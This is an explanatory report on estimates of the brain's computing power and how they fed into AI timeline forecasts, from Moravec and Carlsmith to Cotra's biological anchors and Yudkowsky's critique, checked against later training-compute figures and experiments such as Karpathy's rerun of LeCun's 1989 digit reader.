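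A 2020 experiment gave this view some support. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. This required a network with seven layers, which used about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

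Carlsmith found the result interesting but gave it little weight. The team expected that a smaller network might do the job, and it had tried to predict every spike to the millisecond, which a brain may not need. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system performs. For example, meteorologists need a supercomputer to forecast a hurricane, even though a hurricane could not be used to do a supercomputer's work.

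Carlsmith uses a graphics chip to show that counting parts can greatly overestimate computing power. The Nvidia V100 has about 20 billion transistors, runs at about a billion cycles a second and performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor, which does very little by itself, or like a whole circuit. Recordings from animals give some reason to suspect that counting the brain's parts also gives too high a figure, because the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying patterns.

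Counting the parts of a nervous system reveals little about how it works. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Researchers had plenty of computing power but did not know enough about the worm's neurons. Even at Beniaguev's 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, simulating all 302 neurons would take only 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one V100 provides.

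### Comparisons with programs and physical limits

Carlsmith's second method followed Moravec in comparing parts of the brain with programs. Moravec had put the retina at a billion calculations a second. More recent networks, trained to predict the exact signals the retina sends to the brain, would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times as much. Part of the gap comes from the choice of task. Moravec's figure covers only edges and movement, not other things the retina does, such as adapting to changes in light, while reproducing every spike may take more computing than the retina's job requires. Scaling up to the whole brain widens the range further, because the brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses.

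Carlsmith compared the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. The network takes about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so it would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. Carlsmith then guessed how much larger the network would have to be to match human vision properly, and what share of the brain does comparable work. In his middle case, the network has to be 100 times larger and the share is between 0.01% and 0.1%, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. He described these guesses as made up and doubted that the share has a true value.

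The third method sets an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, a result in physics, any device that erases a bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An addition or multiplication that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, so a computer running on the same power could perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ of these operations a second.

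This is not a strict limit on what it takes to match a brain, because a device can in principle calculate without erasing anything, and the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP. But biology seems to use far more energy than the minimum. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times as much heat as erasing one bit requires. The estimates based on dendrites are at or slightly above the ceiling. If they were right, the brain would have to do at least as much useful calculation per joule as an ideal computer, which is hard to believe of cells that use so much energy on a spike.

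The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. The research group AI Impacts estimated that signals cross connections in the brain between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second. The few computers it examined had about 1.7 billion such crossings a second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, they perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these figures. The brain may not have the same ratio, because computers are built to do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch.

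Carlsmith gave the most weight to the count of spikes and adopted its range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as his overall estimate. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Fugaku, a billion-dollar Japanese supercomputer, reached 4 × 10¹⁷. If Carlsmith's range is right, some computers were already fast enough to run a program with human abilities, though they would also have needed enough memory and the ability to move data fast enough, and someone would still have had to create the program.

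### From a speed to a date

Cotra therefore asked how much computation it would take to train such a program, and when somebody could afford it. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists the six biological anchors she used as possible answers.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person reaches full ability after about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, only about three times the training compute of GPT-3. Cotra gave this anchor little weight. A child is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and artificial networks need far more examples than people do. The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared. It comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and Cotra gave it 10% of the weight.

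Three neural-network anchors lie in between and received most of the weight. They assume a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and use what was known about scaling to estimate how much training it would need. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training examples per parameter, which DeepMind published two years after Cotra's report, gives an idea of the size. For a network with 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a brain, the rule from the start of this report gives:

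6 × 10¹⁴ parameters × (20 × 10¹⁴) examples = about 10³⁰ FLOP

This assumes that the network learns something from every step. A network that predicts text does, because it can compare each guess with the next word. But someone who runs a company or designs an experiment may have to wait weeks or years to learn whether a decision was good. If an example lasts a million steps instead of one, it takes a million times as much computing, and the total rises to 10³⁶ FLOP. Cotra called the length of an example the horizon, and her three anchors assumed short, medium and long horizons, from seconds to years. The choice of horizon therefore affects the total more than the factor of 10,000 in Carlsmith's range for the brain.

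The sixth anchor uses the human genome. Since the genome contains the instructions for building a brain that can learn, Cotra supposed that a network might need only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, which is under a billion. But she gave this network a very long horizon, because evolution tested each version of those instructions over a whole lifetime.

To turn an amount of computation into a date, Cotra needed three more assumptions: how quickly computing gets cheaper, how much developers will spend on a training run, and how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed. Multiplying the three rates gives the growth in "effective" computation. The forecast date is the year in which an affordable training run reaches the required amount. Cotra's range of requirements therefore produced a range of dates. The blogger Scott Alexander gives her results in *Biological Anchors*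 (2022): a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### What the uncertainty costs

Carlsmith's range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000. What that means for a forecast depends on how fast computation grows:

| Growth in computation | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 27 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 23 |
| 4.1-fold a year | 6.5 |
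| 10.7-fold a year | 4 |

The first row is the pace of Moore's law, and the second is the recent improvement in AI chip performance per dollar. The third is close to the growth in training compute that Sevilla and colleagues found after 2010. At that third pace, brain estimates of 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s give dates only six or seven years apart for when a company can train a model with as much computation as a brain performs in a human lifetime.

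The neural-network anchors are more sensitive. A larger network also needs more examples, so training one that is 10,000 times larger can take up to 100 million times as much computation. That adds 13 years at 4.1-fold annual growth and 53 years at the pace of Moore's law.

Training compute also can't keep growing this fast forever, because much of the growth comes from rising budgets. Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would level off at about 1% of the US economy, after which training compute would grow little faster than chips improve. If the requirement is low, developers reach it while budgets are still rising, and an error of a factor of 10,000 shifts the date by a few years. If it is high, they reach it in the slow period, and the same error shifts the date by decades. This is one reason Cotra's forecast gives a chance of more than 20% that transformative AI comes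 only after 2100 or never.

Cotra's largest known error was underestimating how quickly better methods would make training more efficient. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports John Crox's comparison of the assumptions in such forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close. But she assumed that training would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a threefold gain. Overall, she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

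Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because she thought researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad task nobody has yet achieved. She warned that she had spent less time on this assumption than on the other main parts of her model.

By Alexander's estimate, computation had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. That takes about 22 years if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 if it grows 10.7-fold a year. The mistake about methods therefore moves the date by about ten years. In a forecast anchored to a human lifetime, going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other moves the date by less than that at either growth rate.

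### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the approach entirely. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists of imaginary conversations. In the first, set in 1988, Moravec compares computers with the brain and predicts human-level AI for about 2010. The last is with Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He notes that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. The computation an AI system needs depends on its design and on how much its builders understand. If they understand little, even the most computation they can afford may not be enough, but a good discovery may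 make a much smaller amount sufficient. A forecaster would have to know what people will discover and when, which can't be learned by measuring the brain.

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's allowance for better methods did not answer this, because it assumes that methods improve steadily. He expected a new approach that would make calculations based on existing methods irrelevant. He also thought such forecasts had a poor record. Moravec's date had passed without human-level AI, and Cotra's median fit an old joke that AI is always thirty years away.

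Only a few people have made detailed forecasts of this kind, and they borrowed from each other, so their record is weak evidence. The main argument is stronger, and Carlsmith's own work supports it. Counting the parts of a V100 chip gives an estimate of its computing power that is 200,000 times too high, even though engineers know exactly how the chip works. Nobody has shown that counting synapses gives a more accurate estimate for the brain.

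Cotra's defenders replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the anchors. They said the anchors were meant to set bounds on the computation needed, not to pinpoint it, and that Cotra had not claimed AI must come from existing methods. In their view, if developers could afford to train a brain-sized network on very long tasks, or even to repeat the work of evolution, they would probably succeed by brute force. A better method, such as Yudkowsky's new approach, would only bring the date forward. On this reading, the calculation gives a soft upper limit on how long AI will take.

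Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. In the essay, his imaginary opponents call their estimate a soft upper bound, and he partly concedes the point by separating two claims. The first is that calculations from biology are of very little help in predicting when AI will arrive. The second is that Cotra's dates were too late, a claim he based on his own view of AI and not on any flaw in the calculation.

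The defence works for the later part of Cotra's forecast but not for the earlier part. An upper limit can support a high chance of transformative AI by 2100, but not a chance of only 10% by 2031, because the 2031 figure depends on how likely developers are to need far less computation than the limit. Yudkowsky said nobody could work that out from a brain. The limit is also uncertain in a way that more computation doesn't fix, because Carlsmith's figures assume the right software, and training produces it only if the method works at that scale and there is enough to learn from.

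Other critics accepted the framework but doubted the numbers. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model amounted largely to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since any requirement becomes affordable if prices fall for long enough. He also pointed out that little research supported the assumption about methods. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that methods would improve faster than Cotra expected. He thought her model was too confident because it used single values for key rates that are uncertain and change over time.

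### How the forecast has changed

By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, according to Alexander, who supposes she has since moved it even earlier. One reason was that her forecast now required less capable AI. She had come to think that AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough, because it would quickly produce the remaining advances.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox later changed only the growth rates in Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's figures, and got 2030 without any new measurement of the brain.

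Alexander agreed partly with each side of the dispute. As of early 2026, he had not seen the shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Training compute and better methods had driven progress at rates forecasters could measure, much as Cotra had assumed. The growing use of longer reasoning since 2024 was a real change, but he thought it too small to count as a new paradigm. On timing, though, he sided with Yudkowsky, who had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed early or people would find better ones in the meantime.

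Alexander also found that the choice of anchor made little difference. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same dates as one using all six. He could not tell whether this was luck or a sign that the method worked.

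## Whether abilities arrived when the hardware estimates said they would

Computers have now passed most of the levels of computing power that forecasters derived from the brain, so those estimates can be compared with what AI could do at the time. The test is fair only if the forecaster made the estimate before anyone knew the result and named an ability that an outsider could recognise. The forecaster must also have specified the type of machine, because a cheap computer, the largest supercomputer and a training cluster reach the same level many years apart.

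The date when hardware reached Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS depends on which machine is counted. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, converted the figure to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer for climate research, passed that speed in 2002, and Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card, reached it in 2020. In Yudkowsky's imaginary conversation, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, but that was his date for a supercomputer. By his own account, Moravec expected the computing power he then thought necessary to be available in a $10,000 machine in about 2020 or 2030.

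### Moravec's forecasts

Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* named both abilities and computing power. It described four generations of general-purpose robots, with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. Moravec expected the first generation by 2010 and the last by 2040. His book *Robot*, from the same period, put the second and third at about 2020 and 2030.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
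|---|---|---|
| 100 million MIPS in a supercomputer | By about 2008 | 2002 |
| 100 million MIPS for about $1,000 | 2020s | 2020, on a graphics card |
| Vacuum cleaner that learns its way around a home | Before 2010 | About 2010 |
| Human-sized robot for almost any simple chore (5,000 MIPS) | 2010 | Missed |
| Robot that improves at its job through reward (100,000 MIPS) | 2020 | Missed, except in laboratories |
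| Robot that learns by rehearsing in simulation (5 million MIPS) | 2030 | Early versions in laboratories |
| Robot with human intellect (100 million MIPS) | 2040 | Open |

The hardware forecasts did well, but the second came true only because of graphics chips, whose advantage Moravec had thought might be fleeting. An ordinary desktop processor still reaches only a few hundred thousand MIPS. Grace's conversion also helps his forecast. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the threshold is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which Nvidia's RTX 5090 reached in 2025 for $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

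Moravec's forecast for memory failed. He noticed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he found the same ratio in the brain by allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. A machine with 100 million MIPS should therefore have 100 terabytes. The RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of that. This is too little even for GPT-3, whose parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Cheap machines reached the speed he estimated for the brain without the memory to hold a large network.

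The forecast for robots failed more clearly, because the computing power he asked for was available. Desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* repeated the 2010 forecast unchanged as late as 2008. In 2010, a Berkeley team programmed the PR2, a roughly human-sized robot that cost $400,000, to fold towels. It folded all 50 towels in a test but took about 25 minutes per towel. When 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, a remote human operator still had to guide it through chores it had not learned.

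Moravec's predictions were more accurate for simpler machines. He expected 1,000 MIPS, which he equated with the brain of a guppy, to be enough for vehicles that find their own way around warehouses. By 2004 his company Seegrid was building such vehicles with about that much computing power.

If computing power is what matters, Moravec argued, robots should match each animal's abilities as their computers reach the power of its brain. He would be proved wrong if people found skills that robots can't acquire "even after they have enough computer power to match the whole brain". Since 2019 Tesla has fitted its cars with computers that perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ simple operations a second, more than his figure for a human brain. For years afterwards, the company still told drivers to watch the road. This counts against the idea that abilities arrive with the hardware. It doesn't show that brains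 have some ability computers lack, because Moravec set no deadline and the software may have been late.

Others have scored Moravec more generously. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that Moravec-style forecasts put cheap insect-level systems in the 2010s and the first sub-human ones in the 2020s, and that these forecasts "are holding up". But in 1998 Moravec thought robots had already reached the insect level, so the forecasts Gwern judged to be holding up had a later date for insects than Moravec's own. "Sub-human" is also too vague to test.

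### A brain for three dollars an hour

In 2015 Grace calculated that running as much computing as Moravec estimated the brain does would cost about $3 an hour at the prices of the time. In about 2009, the hardware would have become cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour. She wrote that the robot revolution would already have begun if Moravec's estimate, her conversion and her prices were right, and if hardware mattered much more than software.

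It had not, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong. Her conversion and prices are unlikely to explain the error. She expected computing to become ten times cheaper every four years, so even a tenfold error in either would have moved the date by only four years. The more likely sources of error are the estimate of the brain and the assumption about how much software matters.

People who want to keep the threshold can choose a higher estimate. Grace gave prices for four of these. One came from Kurzweil, and the other three came from a 2008 study in which Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. The last column updates her prices, assuming that a chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s rents for $2 an hour.

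| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Cost per hour in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | $0.15 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $50 |
| Simulation of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Simulation of electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Simulation of the brain's chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | $50 billion |

A theory that allows all these values is consistent with any delay. The three highest figures are also for copying a brain in detail, which may take far more computation than matching its abilities. Grace expected the cost of simulating spiking neurons to fall to $100 an hour by 2027, but it is still about fifty times that because prices have fallen more slowly than she assumed.

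Moravec and Grace also disagreed about how expensive a computer should count. Moravec set a limit of about $1,000 for a robot's computer. Grace pointed out that a machine doing the work of someone earning $50 an hour, day and night for three years, would be worth about a million dollars. By her reasoning, computers reached his hardware threshold more than a decade earlier than his price limit implied, so the lack of humanlike robots in 2015 is stronger evidence against his view.

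Yudkowsky explains the delay by saying that Moravec ignored training, an explanation *Bio Anchors* takes from Scott Alexander. At the speed Moravec estimated, a brain performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in the billion seconds it takes to grow up, which would have cost about $830,000 at Grace's prices. Training can therefore explain the delay only if a machine needs far more computation than a child does, or if nobody knew how to train it. Yudkowsky put the computation required somewhere between that of a childhood and that of the whole of evolution.

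### Passing the lifetime estimate

Cotra's lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP includes training. Most of the later figures below are estimates by Epoch AI, and the last is an extrapolation.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Compared with 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1/2,000,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1/6 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1/3 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times |
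| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 times |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64 times |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |
| Largest runs of 2026 | About 3 × 10²⁷ | 3,000 times |

The recent figures are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction for well-documented models and by a factor of 31 for the most speculative ones. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for Grok 4 unless GPT-4.5 was much larger than Epoch AI thinks. But even if the table's figure for Claude Opus 4 is 31 times too high, the model still used more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

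Google's PaLM was probably the first model to pass the lifetime estimate by a clear margin, in April 2022. It could explain jokes, and it solved 58% of a set of arithmetic word problems, close to the average for children aged 9 to 12. It also made up facts and was unreliable on long tasks. A year later GPT-4, trained with 21 lifetimes of computation, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam but in the bottom twentieth in programming contests. Abilities did not change suddenly at 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4's were more uneven than any human's.

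The idea of a sharp threshold fails even allowing for the uncertainty about the brain. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies a lifetime total of between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero passed the lower end by 2017, and Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, passed the upper end in February 2025. Models improved greatly over those eight years but never became able to do everything a person can. The largest machines have also passed the estimates of the brain's speed without reaching that level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they total 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith thought a brain was at all likely to need.

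The lifetime estimate has been the better rough guide. Anyone who expected AI to take over skilled intellectual work within a few orders of magnitude of 10²⁴ FLOP would have been about right. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* quotes Cotra as giving this anchor a median about three orders of magnitude above the raw figure, or 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs have only just reached that level, so it is too early to say whether her adjusted estimate failed.

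Cotra had nevertheless doubted the anchor, partly because it implied that companies could already have built transformative AI. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP, and several companies could have paid for much more. She reasoned that they would have done so if that would have produced transformative AI. Her argument assumes that companies knew what to build. Companies could have afforded to train a model like GPT-4 in 2019, and it would have been very valuable, but nobody made one.

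The table also shows that the amount of computation determines little by itself. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 300,000-fold increase in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, which covers most of the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero used half as much computation as GPT-3 and could only play Go, though it did so better than any human. GPT-3 could translate, do simple arithmetic and solve anagrams without special training. At the top of the range, Grok 4 learned from more data than any model before it, yet Transformer reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

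### Comparisons with animals

Comparing a network with an animal on a single task avoids having to decide what counts as human-level AI. Cotra had suggested that image-recognition programs did about as well as bees with about as much computation. In 2021 an intern at Open Philanthropy tested this using the results of a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues.

In Zhang's experiment, bees flew into a maze and saw a sample picture, then four others. They got sugar water if they landed at the one that matched. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. After three days of practice with identical pairs, the bees had to choose a different picture of the same kind of thing. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The pictures were so far away that the bees saw them at only about 20 × 20 pixels.

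A bee's brain has about a million neurons, and Carlsmith's method gives the relevant third of it about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. If the bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The intern compared this with a 2019 network that sorted 32 × 32 pixel pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. The network was right 73% of the time, while the bees would have managed about 55% with five options. The network needed about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. Since the bee had to look at five pictures, a fair comparison counts five for the network too, which means it used closer to 200 times less computation than the bee. Counting only one picture for the network makes the difference a thousandfold.

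The comparison favours the network in other ways too. Its developers built it for this kind of task, while a bee's brain also has to control flight, navigate and find food. They first trained the network on tens of thousands of labelled pictures, whereas the bees had practised only with identical pictures and worked out the categories for themselves. The five-second figure was a guess, and Carlsmith's method is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction. Entering the full thousandfold difference in Cotra's model moved her median from about 2050 to 2035, but the intern recommended moving it only to about 2045.

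A bee may also get some of its ability from how it moves. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a computer model in which a bee's flight movements shape the signals that reach its brain, so that very few neurons can recognise complex patterns. If real bees work this way, counting their neurons leaves out part of how they recognise patterns, and a network given a still picture is solving a different problem.

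In 2014 Charles Cadieu and colleagues compared networks with monkeys more directly. They showed monkeys pictures of objects for a tenth of a second each while recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the brain's recognition of objects. They trained simple classifiers of the same kind to name the objects from either the monkeys' neural signals or the output of one of several networks. The best network, an improved version of AlexNet, did about as well as the neurons.

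AlexNet uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. Moravec's estimate for a monkey, 5 million MIPS, is about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s by Grace's conversion, or some 150 times as much. Roughly half of a macaque's cortex deals with vision, so the network apparently matched one of the monkey's visual abilities with much less computation than Moravec's method assigns to the visual cortex. But a monkey's visual cortex also judges distance and movement. In 2018 Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues found that networks confused much the same objects as monkeys and people did, but differed from them in which individual pictures were hard to classify.

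These networks matched a narrow ability with about a hundredth of the computation estimated for the animal's brain, so that ability did not have to wait for hardware equal to the whole brain. This fits better with treating a brain's computation as an upper limit on what is needed than as a threshold that hardware must reach. How much computation it would take to match everything else the animal does remains unknown from these results.

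### Why mathematics came before housework

By November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed the result by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Robots still lagged far behind people at ordinary physical work. A single estimate of the brain's computing power can't explain this gap, since the same brain does both mathematics and physical work. Moravec's generations of robots suggest the opposite order. The first has a reptile's ability to get around, and only the last can "abstract and generalize".

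In 1998, though, Moravec also described human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks, which he expected to stay dry until about the middle of the 21st century. This picture fits the record much better. One early sign of the flood he mentioned was EQP, a program that in 1996 proved a conjecture mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which is as much computing as a human brain does in a second and a half by Moravec's figure.

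Moravec explained the order by evolution. Animals have had to recognise things and move around for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does both very efficiently. It does arithmetic so badly that a few hundred neurons wired for the purpose could do in milliseconds what takes a person minutes. Computers should therefore overtake people first in skills that evolution had no time to improve. The prediction held for mathematics and housework but not for vision. Vision is far older than language, yet networks rivalled monkeys at recognising objects in 2014, years before they could write a coherent page. Social interaction also doesn't fit his map, because chatbots could hold a convincing conversation before robots could clear a table.

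The explanation also gives no dates. Now that the result is known, someone could choose a figure for how efficiently the brain does mathematics so that it fits the result, much as Moravec did for Kasparov's chess.

Differences in available data explain the exceptions better. People have written down an enormous amount of language and mathematics and put billions of photographs online, but few have recorded what their hands do and feel. Reading GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens at five a second would take about 1,900 years. Physical Intelligence trained its robot model π0, released in 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is a little over one year. If robots lag because they lack data rather than hardware, the threshold argument fails for physical skills.

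Its defenders can answer that computation can produce the missing experience. In 2019 OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated practice to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. The hand succeeded 60% of the time with moderately scrambled cubes and 20% with the hardest ones. That is impressive for a hand that had never practised on a real cube, but it covers one task with one rigid object. Simulators are much worse at modelling cloth, food and clutter.

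Robots also have to act in real time. A model can work on a proof for days, but a robot that is about to fall has a fraction of a second to react. If a network with 100 billion parameters has to produce 500 tokens a second to control a body, it needs a continuous 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, either on board or over a very fast connection. This is a good reason for robots to be worse at catching a ball or keeping their balance, but it doesn't explain their trouble with laundry, which can be done slowly. The PR2 could take 25 minutes over each towel, and a robot that could do housework in general would be worth demonstrating even at that speed.

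A forecaster can still use the brain as a yardstick while giving each task its own threshold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that the computation needed to perform a task varies by nine orders of magnitude. It assumes the hardest tasks need about 10²⁴ FLOP a year to run, which is Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, raised by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is more efficient. With that range, some abilities could arrive decades before others. To predict which ones, a forecaster would have to estimate the computation needed for tasks such as mathematics and folding towels before either had been automated.

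## What could have been done with less computing power

To find out whether better methods would have made up for slow machines, someone has to hold the hardware or the size of the network fixed and change the methods, since the question can't be settled from the record of past forecasts. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, ran such a test on the larger of LeCun's two digit readers from 1989, a network with 9,760 parameters.

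### LeCun's network with modern methods

LeCun's group trained the network for three days on 7,291 digits, after which it misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy believed the original images no longer existed, so he took digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to the same 16 × 16 pixels. His copy of the network misread 82, and his laptop trained it in 90 seconds. He then added later methods one at a time:

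| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the training digits | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| None (copy of the 1989 network) | 23 | 82 |
| Modern way of measuring error | 23 | 87 |
| Newer rule for correcting the weights (AdamW) | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and the ReLU curve | 80 | 32 |

After the first change the network got every training digit right but did slightly worse on new ones, a sign that it was memorising. The shifted images and dropout both work against this. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so the network can't rely on any particular combination of them. The ReLU curve by itself made little difference.

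Later methods cut the network's mistakes by about 60% without making it larger or slower to run. But Karpathy estimated that training it on the 1989 workstation would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. Finding the right methods would have taken longer. The five runs in the table alone would have taken almost four weeks on that machine, and Karpathy also tried ideas that failed, even though he already knew which methods had worked for other people. He judged each change by its effect on the test digits, so the final figure is probably a little too good.

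More data helped too. With 50,000 training digits, about seven times as many, the 1989 methods made 54 mistakes and the modern methods made 24. Extra data slows down training, although Karpathy pointed out that it doesn't slow down the trained network. His run with the old methods went through the 50,000 digits 100 times. That is 30 times as many examples as were used to train the original network, and it would have taken the workstation three months. Fewer passes might have been enough, but a larger collection of digits would have had limited use in 1989 without a faster computer.

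By then Karpathy was running out of easy improvements. A small Transformer for images, with about the same number of parameters and operations, did worse than LeCun's design. He concluded that further progress would have required a larger network, and that if he had gone back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

### AlexNet on the computers of the 1990s

A workstation could handle reading digits, but sorting photographs took millions of times more computation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* supports the figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet with a second estimate of 5 × 10¹⁷, which is the training time multiplied by an assumed one-third of the two graphics cards' peak speed. The table uses the second estimate and generously counts each instruction as one FLOP for the machines rated in MIPS.

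| Machine | Speed in FLOP/s | Training time at full speed | At a tenth of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher's computer, 1990 (1 MIPS) | 10⁶ | 16,000 years | 160,000 years |
| Typical AI researcher's computer, 1998 (500 MIPS) | 5 × 10⁸ | 32 years | 320 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.07 × 10¹² | 5 days | 8 weeks |
| ASCI White, 2000 | 4.9 × 10¹² | 28 hours | 12 days |

ASCI Red was the first computer to pass 10¹² FLOP/s in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* describes a machine of 104 cabinets, covering 2,500 square feet, that Intel built for a defence-focused US programme. At full speed, ASCI Red would have trained AlexNet in about the time Krizhevsky's two graphics cards took. Enough raw speed therefore existed fifteen years before AlexNet, but only in a machine that no vision researcher could have had exclusive use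 of for weeks.

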